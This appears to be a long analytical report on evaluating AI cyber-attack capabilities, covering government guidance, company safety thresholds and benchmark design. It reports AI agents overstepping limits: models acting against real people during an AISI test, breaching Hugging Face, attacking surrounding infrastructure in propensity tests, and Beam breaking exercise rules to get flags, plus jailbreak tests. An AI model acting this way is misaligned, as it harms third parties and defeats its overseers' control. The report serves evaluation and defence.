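In 73 of the 106 Thwart entries, the draft states that standard cybersecurity practices apply (counting one that has "patches" where it presumably means "practices"). Of these, 39 add nothing except references:

| Function | Subcategories | Standard practices apply | Nothing further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 22 | 20 |
| Identify | 21 | 18 | 5 |
| Protect | 22 | 12 | 6 |
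| Detect | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Respond | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **106** | **73** | **39** |

One could read this as a gap in the guidance, since finding no AI-specific considerations doesn't show that there are none. Many of the entries list their AI-specific references as "pending additional inputs". In 13 of the 73, Megas and colleagues refer the reader to the Defend column. That column is mostly about using AI tools, so it helps little if an organisation has none. In eight of the 24 Thwart entries with priority 1, they write that standard practices apply, so a security manager learns that something is urgent but not what to do differently.

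The other reading is that the writers were right and basic security still works. The bare entries are concentrated in Govern, which covers things like understanding the organisation's mission and setting terms with suppliers. Attackers' use of AI probably shouldn't change much of that. Under ID.RA-06, the draft explicitly argues that AI raises the risk and makes attacks easier to carry out, but that the appropriate controls remain the same.

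Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, likewise blames the danger on flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long, which attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes him as saying that the danger is "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls this tolerance "tech on the cheap". Consistent with Horne's account, Martin reports that when models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

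The second reading is more convincing about which controls to use, and the first about how fast to apply them. "Standard practice" for installing a security update may mean tonight at one company and next month at another. If speed is what sets AI-enabled attacks apart, it would be useful to know which deadlines are now too slow, but the draft gives no deadlines.

Updating software faster also creates a conflict that Thwart does not resolve. Under ID.RA-07, Megas and colleagues give priority 1 to managing changes, because even a minor change could introduce a weakness that attackers exploit with AI. They also give priority 1 to maintaining software. An urgent update repairs software but also changes it, so an organisation has to decide how much testing to skip. The number of updates makes this decision harder. Horne pointed out that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used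 operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

There is also some evidence that good standard practice will not always be enough. The simulated company in AISI's Zero Energy test had single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated endpoint protection (security software on each machine). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two models got through these defences anyway, devising new techniques as they went. Nobody was monitoring or responding, so the test is better evidence about preventive controls than about a complete defence.

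### Advice from Britain and New Zealand

British advice during 2026 kept largely the same measures but shortened the deadlines. In the spring, the NCSC urged defenders to prepare for the most advanced models. The reason, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, is that either defenders or attackers will increasingly use these models to find the flaws in poorly secured systems. The British government was already using them to search its own systems and finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

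AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces an article that AISI wrote with the NCSC. It sets out three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. AISI and the NCSC advise organisations to build the foundations now, so that defenders keep an advantage as models improve. The content overlaps heavily with Defend, but the list of three uses is easier to take in than Defend's 106-row table.

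*Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, from the British technology trade association techUK, summarises the government's April 2026 letter. The letter advises businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. It recommends that boards use the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice and that companies get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for protecting against the most common attacks. It also recommends that companies follow the NCSC's free advice and use its Early Warning service, which helps them act before an incident escalates.

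The letter says openly that the basics still work, while Thwart only implies it. The letter is probably the more useful of the two for a small company with no security team, but it offers much less to a company that already has the certificate and wants to know whether to change anything.

The tone of official guidance had changed by December, when the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. Many organisations will find reducing exposure easier than patching everything within hours, and it partly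 makes up for slow patching because outsiders cannot directly attack a service they cannot reach.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a different approach by giving senior leaders questions to ask. One question in NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* is whether the organisation has a programme for managing vulnerabilities, and whether that programme has to change now that AI may uncover many more of them. The agency regards effective security controls as the best defence and also recommends methods for detecting and containing intruders across the network. A companion guide for technical staff, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, has a section on using AI to find vulnerabilities. The questions for leaders don't specify how quickly an organisation should act, but they make leaders check their current policy, which an instruction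 to follow standard practice does not.

### How far the guidance relies on measurements

These documents use capability tests in very different ways. Much of their advice would hold without such tests. The three steps in the British open letter would be sensible however capable current models were. NIST's August draft is about using AI for analysis and planning, so it depends little on what attackers can do.

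Megas and colleagues support the general claim that AI is becoming more capable in attacks by citing two sets of tests, a published framework for evaluating AI's attack capabilities, and Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign that used AI. They cite the framework again in dozens of rows, including one about telling stakeholders how recovery is going, where the Thwart entry says only that standard practices apply. The citations support having a Thwart focus area, but they don't explain why one control has priority 1 and another priority 3. The Profile also doesn't name a level of capability at which an organisation should change its defences.

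AISI and the NCSC draw on measurements more directly. Their joint article followed AISI research showing rapid progress by agents in realistic attack scenarios, and the December advice responded to a particular test result, which makes it timely. A model's success against a well-protected network is a good reason to reassess risk, but it does not show that patches should be applied within hours. The right deadline depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw once it is public and how often a hurried update breaks something.

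Guidance can also fall behind the tests it relies on. Expert Insights reports an AISI finding that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every five months. If that pace held for a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of $2^{12/5} \approx 5.3$. The newest evidence on attackers' abilities in the Profile is from 2025. An agency can update a blog post in a day, but revising 106 subcategories takes longer. Advice to keep an inventory or limit access permissions will remain useful, but patching deadlines and judgements that a defensive tool is "sufficiently mature" will need regular revision.

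## Threat models and thresholds that say what a test should decide

A test score is a count of completed tasks. To judge whether a score indicates danger, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes who might use the AI system to attack whom, and which obstacle the system would remove for the attacker. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs a threshold, a level of capability above which it will not release the model without stronger safeguards.

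Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles. It would help beginners who could solve none of them a lot, but might only save some time for professional attackers who could already solve them all. If the hard part for both groups is staying hidden after breaking in, which none of the puzzles test, the score is a poor measure of the danger.

### Which stage of an attack gets cheaper

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which Megas and colleagues cite throughout NIST's Cyber AI Profile, is meant to fill this gap. In it, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attacks. For example, finding an unknown flaw in a program can take an expert months, and that expense deters many attackers. If AI does part of the work, more of them can afford to try.

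Rodriguez and colleagues started from more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyber attacks, together with records of major incidents. From these they chose seven typical attacks, favouring those that were common, did serious damage and stood to gain from AI:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a service until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic
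- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page.

They then looked for each attack's bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, effort or skill. They used detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. An evaluator then tests AI on the bottlenecks and records how long it takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the job on other targets. The intended result is a "cost differential score" for the model. Rodriguez and colleagues compare the method to measuring inflation, with a "basket of cyber goods" that evaluators update as attackers change their habits.

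A simple way to write the idea is

$$C_{\text{with AI}} = \sum_i c_i\,(1 - s_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of stage $i$ without AI and $s_i$ is the share of it that AI saves. Take an invented attack that needs 10 hours of reconnaissance, 60 of building an exploit and 30 of everything else. An AI that saves 90% of the reconnaissance only brings the total down from 100 hours to 91. One that saves half of the exploit work brings it down to 70, although its performance on its own stage looks less impressive.

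The first results are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, 50 unpublished puzzles from the testing company Pattern Labs, allowing 30 commands per puzzle. It solved both trivial puzzles, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones, for a total of 11. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (such as avoiding detection), 30% on developing malware, about 11% on reconnaissance and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers any breakthrough ability, and that evaluators were paying too little attention to evasion and to keeping access after a break-in.

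The first conclusion was well supported for that model. The ranking of skills is much less certain, because the two lowest rates match one success in nine and one in 16. The ranking is also out of date, since a later OpenAI model did well enough at exploitation, the weakest skill in 2025, to receive the company's highest danger rating.

A solve rate also doesn't measure how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. A model that solves 40% of evasion puzzles might save an attacker weeks or nothing, depending on how long the work takes without it and how much checking its output needs. The published results are solve rates and a chart of the stages where AI might cut costs, so estimating savings from the solve rates still depends on judgement.

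### From cheaper attacks to more harm

Even an exact cost saving would leave the amount of harm open. A basic estimate of expected harm multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{loss per success}$$

In the invented example, attackers with 10,000 hours to spend can make 100 attempts at 100 hours each. If 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $5 million. If AI cuts each attempt to 70 hours, they can make about 143 attempts, and the expected harm rises to about $7.1 million. This assumes that attackers spend the same total number of hours and that defenders don't improve. If defenders use the same AI to repair flaws and only 3% of attempts succeed, the expected harm falls to about $4.3 million, less than before the AI existed. A test of attack skills can't determine whether the harm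 will rise or fall.

Adding up the stages can also mislead. If an attacker builds an exploit once and uses it against thousands of targets, its cost per attack is already small, so a cheaper exploit changes little. The saving would matter much more for an attack that needs a new exploit for every victim.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, says that OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from AI-enabled cyber attacks. Under the framework, a risk is severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But the three cyber tiers describe what a model can do, so someone still has to judge which capability makes that much harm likely.

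### What the companies count as serious

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes the risk of uplift from that of "autonomy", in which AI carries out the whole attack. Liu and colleagues test autonomy with complete simulated attacks, which suit that risk well. Their use of capture-the-flag puzzles to test uplift is harder to justify, because the AI solves the puzzles by itself and nobody measures how much better a person does with its help.

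OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating a whole attack on a "reasonably hardened" target. Critical requires much more independence. The model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and it committed to halting development of a Critical one until it had specified adequate safeguards.

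Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has a single cyber threshold, defined by outcome. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before the cyber threshold. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the cyber threshold, the company may move the alert threshold.

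Amazon's threshold is about help to people without expertise. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) apply it to one of Amazon's models in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

| Threshold | What the model must make possible | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Attacks on a larger scale, for instance by automating them from start to finish | No skill level given |
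| OpenAI, Critical | Exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or a novel attack on a hardened target | At most, setting a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | No skill level given |
| Amazon | Finding and exploiting high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research allow | A non-expert |

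These thresholds concern different capabilities, so a model can cross one without crossing another. For example, a model that made an expert team twice as productive could cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not Amazon's. A model that taught beginners to exploit valuable flaws might cross Amazon's long before it could carry out any attack on its own.

The baselines differ as well. Amazon compares a model with existing public tools, so the threshold rises as those tools improve. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, which is a fixed baseline, but considers other models when deciding whether a release is acceptable. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, a new release may add little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but if every developer follows it, one release with weak safeguards makes it easier for all of them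 to justify their own.

OpenAI's two documents show that a capability threshold can be only loosely tied to an amount of harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its top tier in almost the same words that the *Preparedness Framework* uses for Critical. Yet the *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, over a hundred times the financial figure in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI had calculated the capability levels from the harm, we would expect them to differ.

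According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. In 2025 the policy had no formal threshold for cyber attacks and listed them only as a capability to study further. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists threshold changes for automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyber attacks.

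### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI's ratings changed quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company began planning as though every new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra.

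"Cannot rule out" matters because OpenAI uses its automated tests as proxies, and they work better for ruling out a capability than for confirming it. A low score can help to show that a model is below a threshold, while a high score calls for more evidence, such as work by human experts. But OpenAI also treats any one-off measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do, so a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities.

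OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the evidence for its final judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less text. Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

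This is strong evidence of skill, but a browser and an operating system do not clearly count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have argued from the wording for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious reading.

Before the rating, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after another of its models breached Hugging Face, and it held back larger runs for longer while smaller-scale work continued. With the rating, it limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and strengthened the safeguards. On tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for Sol. In propensity tests with safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of the tests that offered the opportunity, and Astra never did. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable and released Astra on 3 September,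 27 days after first saying that it might be Critical.

OpenAI applied the 2025 definitions from its *Preparedness Framework* throughout, although it had already found the document too narrow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) called for an approach that goes beyond the framework and covers all stages of training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way.

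### Amazon's decision on Nova 2.0 Lite

In the January 2026 evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, a much weaker model, Krishna and colleagues had to decide whether the model would let a non-expert find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research already allow.

Krishna and colleagues began with automated tests. The model scored above 85% on two sets of security questions, CyberMetric and SECURE-CWET, which shows that it knew the subject but not that it could attack anything. On Cybench's 40 tasks, it improved on Nova 1.0 Pro by 7.5%, which is three more tasks if the figure means percentage points. The improvement was mostly on easy tasks and came when the model had step-by-step guidance. They also read the transcripts and found that the model often spotted a weakness but, on the harder exploitation tasks, usually failed to turn that weakness into a working attack.

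An expert red team then tried the model in practice environments from Hack The Box, a security training platform. The team first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where that failed, and finally worked alongside it. Krishna and colleagues report only one improvement, a "marginal" one in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline" on measures such as time saved. They concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Amazon declared it safe for release.

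That conclusion is probably right, because a model that needs guidance on easy puzzles is unlikely to turn a beginner into a capable attacker, but the published argument has several gaps. The threshold is about non-experts, while the conclusion is that the model would not enable "moderately skilled actors" to exploit "novel" vulnerabilities, which involves different people and a narrower task. The people who worked with the model were experts, and the cyber section describes no trial with beginners. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by contrast, Amazon commissioned an outside study with nearly 800 participants.

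Krishna and colleagues don't say what Cybench score would have counted as too high, how large the red team was, or how many tasks it tried. They mention separate tests of malware development but give no separate result for them. They also don't say whether the model's refusals were switched off. This matters because they describe some of its failures as a sign that its abilities "naturally align" with legitimate security work, but a model may fail to build an exploit simply because it is unable to.

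### Who judges the result

One objection is that companies write vague thresholds and then apply them to products they want to sell. "Reasonably hardened" and "sufficient uplift" could each cover a wide range of models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and OpenAI describes its own as a "holistic judgment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, welcomes some of the changes but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

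Astra's rating is some evidence against the most cynical version of this objection, since OpenAI gave its own product the worst rating available and delayed parts of its development. But OpenAI also decided which safeguards would be good enough and whether Astra had them.

Companies can answer part of the objection by publishing their evidence. Readers can see the gaps in Amazon's argument only because Krishna and colleagues set out the threshold, the tests and the conclusion in one document. OpenAI likewise stated Astra's rating at the top of its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of release. Outsiders can then criticise a decision, though usually after the company has made it, and they can't check results the company leaves out.

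Outside testing can come earlier, but it doesn't always cover whether a model has crossed the cyber threshold. Amazon's report names outside reviewers for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyber. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This could test whether the safeguards on a Critical model work, which is at least as important as the rating but is a separate question from whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes strengthening public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release.

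AISI's Zero Energy result is one public check on the Astra rating. It supports OpenAI's judgement about hardened targets, although nobody was defending the network. AISI published the result three months after the model's release.

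## Tests on single hacking tasks

Google DeepMind's 50 puzzles and Amazon's Cybench runs are examples of the most common kind of cyber test, in which an AI system works through a set of separate tasks and a computer marks the results. These tests are relatively cheap, and an evaluator can reuse the same tasks on the next model.

### How a task suite works

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on its open-weight model, describes a typical set-up. For each task, the evaluator starts a fresh sandbox, a sealed-off environment that usually contains a Linux or Windows machine with standard security tools. The model types commands and reads the result of each before choosing the next. It may attack a separate target machine or work on the sandbox itself. In "white-box" tasks it can read the target's code, while in "black-box" tasks it has to learn about the target by probing it.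 The attempt ends when the model finds the flag (the hidden string) or reaches its limit, which was 1,000 commands in Reflection AI's tests. A program then checks the flag, and the model gets no credit for only giving a plausible account of how to find it.

The sandbox stops the model from looking up answers and protects people outside the test. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explains that it had allowed internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and that it tightened the controls before resuming most of its tests. A test that restricts internet access may therefore understate what a system could do with full access.

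Evaluators usually grade tasks by difficulty. Many also repeat each task, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. AISI ran each task ten times for most of its trends report and five times in its 2026 tests.

### Success rate, repeated attempts and partial credit

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. Evaluators also call it pass@1, because it estimates the chance of solving a task on a single try. Success within $k$ attempts, or pass@k, is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in $k$ tries. If an evaluator has made $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeeded, the usual estimate for that task is

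$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The part after the minus sign is the chance that $k$ attempts, picked at random from the $n$, all failed. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. Partial credit gives points for each stage the system completes, even if it does not finish the task.

Suppose two systems attempt each of four puzzles three times, and every puzzle has four stages. System A solves two of the puzzles every time and never completes the first stage of the other two. System B solves three of the puzzles once each, and all its other attempts stop after the second stage.

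| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 25% |
| Success within three attempts | 50% | 75% |
| Partial credit | 50% | 63% |

A is more reliable, while B can solve more of the puzzles if it gets several tries. If B's failed attempts had stopped after the first stage, its partial credit would have been 44%, and A would have led on that score too. The rankings of real systems also depend on which score is used. In one of Reflection AI's biology tests, Beam ranked eleventh of 13 models by average score but fifth by its best score in three attempts.

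Partial credit is most useful when few systems can finish the tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Systems get credit for milestones on the way to running their own code on the target. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32%, and an older open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. Kimi K3's score came entirely from earlier milestones. It reached the final one on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it on 20 on average. Partial progress can still matter because a skilled attacker could finish what an agent has started, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym*, a paper on a larger test of exploit-building.

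### Capture-the-flag suites

Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles, was for a time one of the standard tests. Siddik cites a score of 22.5%, or nine puzzles, for D-CIPHER, an early multi-agent system. By May 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, frontier models were performing strongly on many of the older benchmarks. Small gaps between good systems on Cybench mean little, since each puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points. Because the puzzles are public, newer models may also have seen solutions during training. Evaluators call this contamination, and it can let a model score well by recalling solutions instead of working them out.

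For its November 2026 report, Reflection AI used 50 puzzles that Irregular has not released. Forty are "Atomic" challenges, which test individual skills such as attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. The other ten come from CyScenarioBench, a set of longer tasks that run from reconnaissance to what an attacker does after breaking in. Because the puzzles are private, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether their difficulty ratings make sense.

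The two best models in Reflection AI's comparison each solved 31 of the 50 puzzles, and the weakest solved six. Most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy puzzles and about half to two-thirds of the 21 medium ones. Each model solved between one and six of the 14 hard puzzles. Only one model solved the single expert puzzle, so the comparison provides very little evidence about expert-level skill.

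Beam solved only nine of the easy puzzles, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. A person who could do the hard puzzles would probably find the easy ones trivial. Irregular's ratings are evidently a rough guide to how hard a task will be for a particular model, and a model's failures on easy tasks don't show that it can't solve harder ones.

Reflection AI tested Beam with its own general-purpose scaffold, which it had not tuned for security work, and acknowledges that a stronger one could raise the score materially. AISI found that two weeks of work on the scaffold for a leading model raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

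### AISI's difficulty levels and saturation

AISI's own suite has 96 tasks, which cover skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). AISI sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives task counts for the 70 used for comparisons with older models. The scores below are from April 2026, when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The expert score comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the other three are approximate figures reported by The Decoder, a technology news site.

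| Level | Experience needed | Tasks (of 70) | Mythos Preview's success rate | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little in security | 18 | 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 | 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

The model had 20 times as many tokens for tasks at the two upper levels, which include practitioner, so comparing its better results on practitioner tasks with its results on apprentice tasks is misleading.

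Models have improved quickly at apprentice-level tasks. According to AISI, they succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by late 2025. Mythos Preview reached 85% months later. AISI's trends report described the apprentice level as under a year's experience, but in July 2026 AISI described it as one to three years. The description has probably changed more than the tasks have, since AISI plots apprentice results from November 2022 to April 2026 as one series. At the expert level, AISI reports that no model had completed any task before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview was succeeding on most attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did slightly better, according to The Decoder.

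These results leave the suite close to saturation, the point at which the best systems nearly always pass and the test can no longer be used to compare them. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI found in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

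AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for some purposes, partly because success rates without it are too high for calculating time horizons. The limit keeps scores below 100%, but a model that beats another under it may be better at hacking or may just waste fewer tokens. AISI has also responded to the high success rates by building harder tests, such as the Zero Energy network.

### Reproducing known vulnerabilities

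Other tests use flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The AI system gets a program's code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Security teams often do the same with a vague bug report to confirm that the problem exists. These tasks are closer to everyday security work than puzzles are, because the programs are large and nobody designed them to be solvable.

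When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. The work also uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 earlier patches that were incomplete.

That 20% is now out of date. When Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym less than a year later, some of the flaws they wanted to include had no triggering input. Writing such inputs is the task CyberGym tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on it that they used it to write the missing ones, then checked its work by hand.

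CyberGym's main task gives the system a description of the flaw, so it doesn't test the system's ability to find it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) adds this step and also covers writing the repair. It has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

Triggering a flaw is also very different from using it to attack someone. Often the program only crashes, which is a nuisance but doesn't give an intruder control. Many flaws that can crash a program can't be used for anything worse.

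### Turning a known flaw into a working exploit

ExploitGym starts where CyberGym's main task ends, with an input that triggers a flaw. The system receives this input, the program and a description of the flaw, and has to turn them into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Success gives it access to a flag that ordinary users of the target can't read. Wang and colleagues assembled 898 such tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the Chrome component that ExploitBench also uses, and 193 from the Linux kernel. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped with access to models and some of the runs.

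Each system had one attempt at each task, with two hours to complete it. The companies had switched off their safety filters, and the targets ran without some of the standard defences that make exploitation harder. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on. These are the results for four of the seven systems they tested, as of May 2026:

| Model | Flags captured | Flags captured through the intended flaw | Successes that survived standard defences |
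|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 17% of the tasks. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many, so the benchmark could become saturated well below 100%. At least 239 tasks are solvable, because systems solved that many different ones across all the experiments, including some longer runs.

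The two-hour time limit also kept some systems from finding more exploits. With six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept finding them, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. A single attempt under a short limit captured nearly all of what Opus 4.6 could do but underestimated Mythos Preview, the stronger model. Low scores also had causes other than lack of skill. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and gave up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even with the external filters off.

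Single-task tests are most useful for comparing defences, because researchers can change one thing about a target and run the same task again, which is rarely possible in a real attack. When Wang and colleagues did this, standard defences stopped most of the exploits. They also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default safety filters back on. The filters blocked it before its first action in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. At an estimated $35 per task, a full run of GPT-5.5 on all 898 tasks cost roughly $31,000, which is probably far less than paying specialists to attempt the same exploits.

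Contamination is less of a worry here than with public puzzles, because many of the flaws have no published exploit for a model to have memorised, though some of the kernel flaws do. Another precaution is to use flaws that became public after the model's training. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.4 built an exploit for a flaw first reported after its training data ended, so it can't have remembered the answer. That exploit failed when the researchers turned the defences on. OpenAI took a similar precaution by building its second exploit test for Astra from recent flaws. Even a test that looks hard can quickly become saturated. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench about six weeks after the British and American institutes first published their comparison, in which the best models fully solved about half of it.

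### Passing the check without doing the task

A system can capture a flag without exploiting the flaw the evaluator intended, which is why the first two columns of the ExploitGym table differ. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them without using the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues found that this happened most often when an agent studying the intended flaw noticed a more powerful one nearby. Occasionally, an agent decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the rest of the program for another.

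Using an unexpected flaw isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, and finding one may take more skill than exploiting the one supplied. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the intended flaw so that every system faces the same problem and defenders can learn how dangerous a particular flaw is. This choice widens Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 16 tasks, when all captured flags are counted, to 37.

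To apply the stricter rule, the researchers used AI judges that read the full record of each attempt. They compared the judges with human experts on 58 attempts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In the other two, the Claude judge accepted an exploit that used a different flaw. For most systems, the researchers used both judges and had people review disagreements, but for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 they used only the Claude judge. If it made mistakes at the same rate for Mythos Preview, about five of the system's 157 successes would be false. That would not change the ranking, though 58 attempts are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Mythos Preview was also given adjusted instructions, which may explain part of its lead over GPT-5.5.

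A more worrying shortcut is to attack something the exercise puts off limits. Reflection AI reports that Gray Swan gave Beam capture-the-flag exercises with clear limits on what it was allowed to attack. Beam stayed within the limits in all five runs of an exercise that it could solve legitimately. When the only way to get the flag was to break the limits, it broke them in four runs out of five. Scoring based only on the flag would have counted those four runs as passes.

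### Single skills and whole attacks

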